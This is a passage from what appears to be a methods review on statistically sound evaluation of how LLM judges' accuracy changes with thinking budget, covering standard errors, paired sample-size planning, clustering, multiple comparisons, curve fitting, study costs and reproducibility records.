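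| Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 14B | Limit in training and inference | Token limit | Average performance | RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB | A newly trained judge at each point |
| Chan and colleagues, J1-7B | Inserting "wait" | Insertions | Overall performance | Four preference datasets | Training data between stages |
| Li and Wagle, Thinking Jev | Cutting off the trace | Token limit and tokens used | Accuracy | JevBench, 231 questions | The limit stated in the prompt |
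| Laddha and colleagues, small open models | Output cap of 10 or 8,192 | Token limit | Accuracy | Answers with references | Prompt and verdict format; for some models, thinking mode and temperature |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | Reasoning on or off | Ratio of tokens used | Accuracy | Several preference benchmarks | Small changes to the prompt |
| *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Qwen3 0.6B to 4B | Thinking on or off | FLOPs | Accuracy | RewardBench | None described |
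| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Six effort levels | Output tokens per task | Macro-F1 and subgoal accuracy | OSWorld-Pro | The steps that count towards the feasibility score |
| Chu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Three effort levels | Level names | Agreement with humans | 2,598 answers | None described |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek | Default or high effort | Effort level | Exact accuracy | 5,003 rubric cases | Date of the runs |
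| Grayzel, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default or high effort | Reasoning tokens | Pass/fail agreement | 200 proofs | None described |
| Kim and colleagues, four reasoning models | More votes or a call per step | Calls | F1 | ProcessBench | Prompt and text judged, when judging by steps |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 1 to 32 combined verdicts | Verdicts | Average score | The paper's main benchmarks | Order of the responses in each run |

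## How many cases and runs does a curve need?

Many of the gains in these studies are only a few points. A different set of cases or a second run could have changed them by as much, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the cases the judge could face, and the judge may give a different verdict on the same case the second time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources. Let q be the judge's chance of being right on a case, n the number of cases, and K the number of verdicts per case. If the experimenter averages the correctness of the K verdicts, the standard error of the accuracy (the typical size of its random error) is

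SE = √( [Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/K] / n ).

Var(q) measures how much the cases differ in difficulty, and E[q(1 − q)] measures the judge's randomness. Collecting more verdicts per case reduces only the second term's contribution to the error, while adding cases reduces both. With one verdict per case, the bracket equals p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. A judge that scores 80% on 500 cases therefore has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of about 80% ± 3.5 points.

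The steady judge and the split judge from the discussion of voting are both 70% accurate, but they benefit differently from repeated verdicts. With 500 cases, their standard errors are:

| Verdicts per case | Steady judge | Split judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.3 |

Real benchmarks are closer to the split judge. Hariri and colleagues had 80 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and the 95% interval for their best model's accuracy still ran from 68.8% to 82.2%.

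This formula applies to averaging verdicts, not to majority voting. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bracket is 1/4 with one verdict and approaches 1/12 as the experimenter averages more. An unlimited majority vote makes every case either right or wrong, which brings the bracket back to 1/4. Voting may therefore improve the judge without making the measurement more precise. For the same reason, Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise.

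### Comparing two budgets on the same cases

Both budgets should judge the same cases, so that the experimenter can compare them case by case. Let b be the share of cases that only the larger budget gets right, and c the share that only the smaller one gets right. The gain is d = b − c, the share of cases on which they disagree in correctness is D = b + c, and the standard error of the gain is

SE = √( (D − d²) / n ).

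Only the cases that the judge gets right at one budget and wrong at the other help show which budget is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, checks whether these cases split more unevenly than coin flips would.

To plan a study, the experimenter can drop the small d² and use

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · D / d² = 7.84 · D / d².

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size d if it exists. If the judge is right at one budget and wrong at the other on 10% of cases, detecting a two-point gain takes 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 cases. If the judge saw different cases at each budget, with accuracy p of about 80%, 2p(1 − p) = 0.32 would replace D, and the test would take about 6,270 cases per budget.

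Thinking Jev's gain at 512 tokens was 3.5 points, with disagreement on 11% of the 231 questions. Reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 740 questions.

Standard sample-size calculators can lead a user to plan for about half the cases a paired comparison needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tried five formulas and tools on a comparison of 65% with 60% accuracy that needed 1,028 paired cases. Three of them give the number of cases per group for an unpaired study. A user who adjusts that number for the correlation between the models, but forgets that both models contribute noise, gets 515.

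### Running the same budget twice

A repeat run shows how much of the disagreement is just randomness. Suppose two runs at the same budget disagree in correctness on 6% of cases, whichever budget it is, and runs at different budgets disagree on 10%. Six of those ten points then come from the judge's randomness, and averaging K verdicts at each budget divides them by K:

n = 7.84 · (0.04 + 0.06/K) / d².

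For a two-point gain, this gives:

| Verdicts per case | Cases | Calls per budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| 4 | 1,080 | 4,310 |
| 16 | 860 | 13,700 |

If labelled cases are plentiful, judging many of them once each takes by far the least compute. Judging the same cases repeatedly makes sense when labels are scarce, or when the experimenter wants a voting curve anyway.

The 60% share for randomness is invented but plausible. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that in paired comparisons of models that solve problems, randomness between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of cases. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to show significance. Pairing lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.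 Wang didn't test judges, so a pilot with two runs per budget is a better guide to their share.

Judges seem to vary in repeatability. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict between two runs on 11 of 82 cases (about 13%). Jev changed its verdict at least once in five runs on about 3% of chemistry cases. Part of this gap comes from the task, since Luna was mostly choosing among several levels and Jev was making pass/fail decisions.

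Repeat runs at identical settings also test the analysis, because the true difference between them is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two samples from the same model this way. If an analysis often finds statistically significant differences between repeat runs, its standard errors are too small or something changed between the runs. The paper cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

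The spread between a few complete runs can't replace a standard error, because every run uses the same cases. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b four times at medium effort on 186 maths problems, and its accuracy stayed between 62.8% and 63.5%. A different set of 186 problems could easily have changed its accuracy by several points.

### Cases that share a prompt

Benchmarks often build several pairs from one prompt, and a judge that misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. Treating such pairs as independent makes the standard error too small. Resampling whole prompts corrects this, as does using a standard-error formula for clustered data. When Miller applied such a formula to a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

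For planning, Kotawala multiplies the required number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of cases per group and r is the within-group correlation of the per-case differences between budgets. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 500 pairs give about as much precision as 278 independent pairs. The two presentation orders of a pair belong to the same group, as do several rubric criteria applied to one response.

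Larger groups can matter even more. In one comparison of two models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Kotawala calculated that 432 questions were needed if all were independent and 13,621 after grouping them by subject. The gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects. An experimenter who wants to claim that a budget helps on subjects outside the benchmark should group by subject too.

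### Testing several budgets and choosing the best

Testing three judges at five budgets gives 12 tests, because each judge has four steps between neighbouring budgets. If none of the steps had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which raises the required number of cases by about 75% here. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Rao and Callison-Burch applied Holm's method to 27 comparisons between Jev and the LLM judges, and the number of significant differences fell from eight to four. Naming one main comparison in advance, such as the smallest budget against the largest, avoids most of the need for extra cases.

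To show that a curve is flat, the experimenter should choose a margin in advance and check that the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy lies inside it. A non-significant difference is not enough to show this. If two compute levels give different verdicts on 10% of cases but are equally accurate, a margin of two percentage points takes about 2,140 cases. Rao and Callison-Burch used a margin of five points and acknowledge that they chose it afterwards.

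Picking the highest-scoring budget and reporting its score on the same cases exaggerates its accuracy. Suppose all five budgets are truly 80% accurate, any two disagree on 10% of cases, and the benchmark has 500 cases. The highest of the five scores will average about 81.2%. The experimenter should choose the budget on one set of cases and report its accuracy on another. Hariri and colleagues require this split for any adjustable value, such as a confidence threshold.

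Rao and Callison-Burch measured this effect for a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the rest to an LLM judge. On HelpSteer2, the system beat the best single judge by 0.6 points when they chose the confidence threshold on the same cases they used for scoring. When they chose on one half of the data and scored on the other half, the system did 0.9 points worse than the best single judge.

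### Fitting a curve to the points

A log-linear fit, accuracy = a + b · log₂(budget), assumes that every doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points of accuracy. A rising line has no upper limit, so it eventually passes 100%.

A saturating fit assumes a ceiling. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, derive one for models that solve problems:

F(N) = F_max · (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ),

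where N is the number of attempts or rounds of rethinking. The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance p of success on every problem, and that a model which finds the right answer never abandons it. It also counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is right, which is a poor description of a judge, since five coin flips between two responses include the better one 97% of the time.

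Neither form can rise and then fall, as several measured curves do. And a few points can't tell them apart. The invented saturating curve below has a ceiling of 87%, and each doubling closes a fifth of the remaining gap:

| Thinking tokens | Log-linear | Saturating |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 73.6% |
| 2,000 | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 4,000 | 78.0% | 78.4% |
| 8,000 | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| 16,000 | 82.0% | 81.5% |
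| 128,000 | 88.0% | 84.2% |

Over the first five budgets, the curves differ by at most half a point. If the judge's verdicts at any two budgets differ on 10% of cases, detecting the bend with 80% power would take nearly 6,000 cases. At 128,000 tokens the curves' predictions are almost four points apart, so the extrapolation depends mostly on which formula the experimenter picked.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that F_max is hard to determine, and suggest running the model with a very large N to see where performance levels off. That is sensible, but measuring the plateau leaves much less need to extrapolate to it. Even a measured plateau may result from wrong labels. A fitted curve is still useful for estimating accuracy between tested budgets. To estimate the curve's uncertainty, the experimenter should resample the cases and refit the curve each time, since all the points are measured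 on the same cases.

### The cost of one complete study

A study with 500 pairs, two presentation orders, five budgets, 16 samples and three judges needs 500 × 2 × 5 × 16 × 3 = 240,000 calls. At an average of 4,000 output tokens per call, that is 960 million output tokens.

The output would cost about $1,780 with Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at the list prices Rao and Callison-Burch give for September and October 2026. It would cost about $8,310 with the same companies' more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Reading 2,000 input tokens per call would add roughly a tenth to the cost.

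The next table uses the earlier assumptions about disagreement and counts the two orders as two extra runs of the same pair. The detectable gain is for one comparison between two budgets, with 80% power. In the row with three budgets, each budget is double the one before, and the traces use each budget fully.

| Design | Calls | Output tokens | Detectable gain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
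| Full study | 240,000 | 960 million | 2.6 points | – |
| 4 samples | 60,000 | 240 million | 2.7 | Voting curves for larger votes |
| 1 sample | 15,000 | 60 million | 3.3 | Voting curves; separating random flips from position bias |
| One random order per pair | 120,000 | 480 million | 2.6 | Position-consistent accuracy |
| Smallest, middle and largest budget | 144,000 | 650 million | 2.6 | Most of the curve's shape |
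| One judge | 80,000 | 320 million | 2.6 | Whether other judges behave the same way |
| 250 pairs | 120,000 | 480 million | 3.6 | Precision everywhere |
| 2,000 pairs, 1 sample | 60,000 | 240 million | 1.7 | Voting curves; needs 1,500 more labels |

Taking fewer samples per pair saves the most calls and loses the least precision. Going from 16 samples to 4 removes three quarters of the calls and barely changes the smallest gain the experiment can detect. Using the remaining calls on 2,000 pairs with one sample each is even better, if the experimenter can get that many reliable labels.

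Voting curves don't need 16 samples of every pair at every budget. The experimenter could judge 2,000 pairs once in each order, then, at only the smallest and largest budgets, collect 15 more verdicts per order for 200 of those pairs. This would take 96,000 calls and less than half the original number of tokens.

If each of five budgets is double the one before, the largest uses just over half of all the tokens, so dropping a small budget saves little. With an open model, the experimenter can use Lorup's method of requesting a verdict at several points along one long trace. This gives verdicts at all five budgets from the same trace and cuts the tokens almost in half. However, the method measures only the effect of stopping early, and the prompt can't tell the judge its limit.

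Under these assumptions, 500 pairs are not enough to detect a two-point gain, because even with unlimited samples per pair the smallest detectable gain is 2.5 points. Correcting for 12 comparisons raises the full study's smallest detectable gain from 2.6 to 3.4 points, and a design effect of 1.8 raises it to 4.5. The study could then detect a gain like the 5.7 points that Zhang and colleagues measured when they turned reasoning on, but not the difference between neighbouring effort levels, which is often a point or less.

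### What to report and store

Hariri and colleagues ask researchers to report the whole procedure behind a result, the structure of the benchmark, the exact quantity they estimate and how they calculate the uncertainty. For a judge, the procedure includes the order of the responses and the rules for ties and unreadable verdicts.

Exact replay, one of two kinds of reproducibility, reconstructs the same outputs and decisions. It requires the raw outputs, any scores used to combine them, and a random seed for each sample. The software should derive that seed from the run, the case and the sample number, so that each sample keeps its seed even if calls finish in a different order. The record should also include the software version, number format, quantization (how coarsely the software stores the weights) and batching, because small numerical differences can change one token and then the rest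 of the trace, even with greedy decoding.

Distributional reproducibility means that an independent rerun gives a statistically compatible result. A paper that claims this kind of reproducibility should define "compatible" and state which sources of variation the claim covers. Fixing the seed doesn't help, because it repeats one random outcome without showing how much other outcomes would differ.

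Hariri and colleagues also caution that resampling the cases in a stored set of outputs doesn't measure the variation from generating new ones. Their caution is too strict for independent randomness in each verdict, because Miller's standard error already includes the spread this adds to the cases' scores. But they are right about anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as a provider's update, which can only be measured with runs on different days.

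Experimenters usually can't replay a closed judge's run exactly, because the provider controls the hardware and software. They can still store every verdict with its case, order, budget, sample number, token count and time, so that others can recalculate the curve and compare it with a new run.
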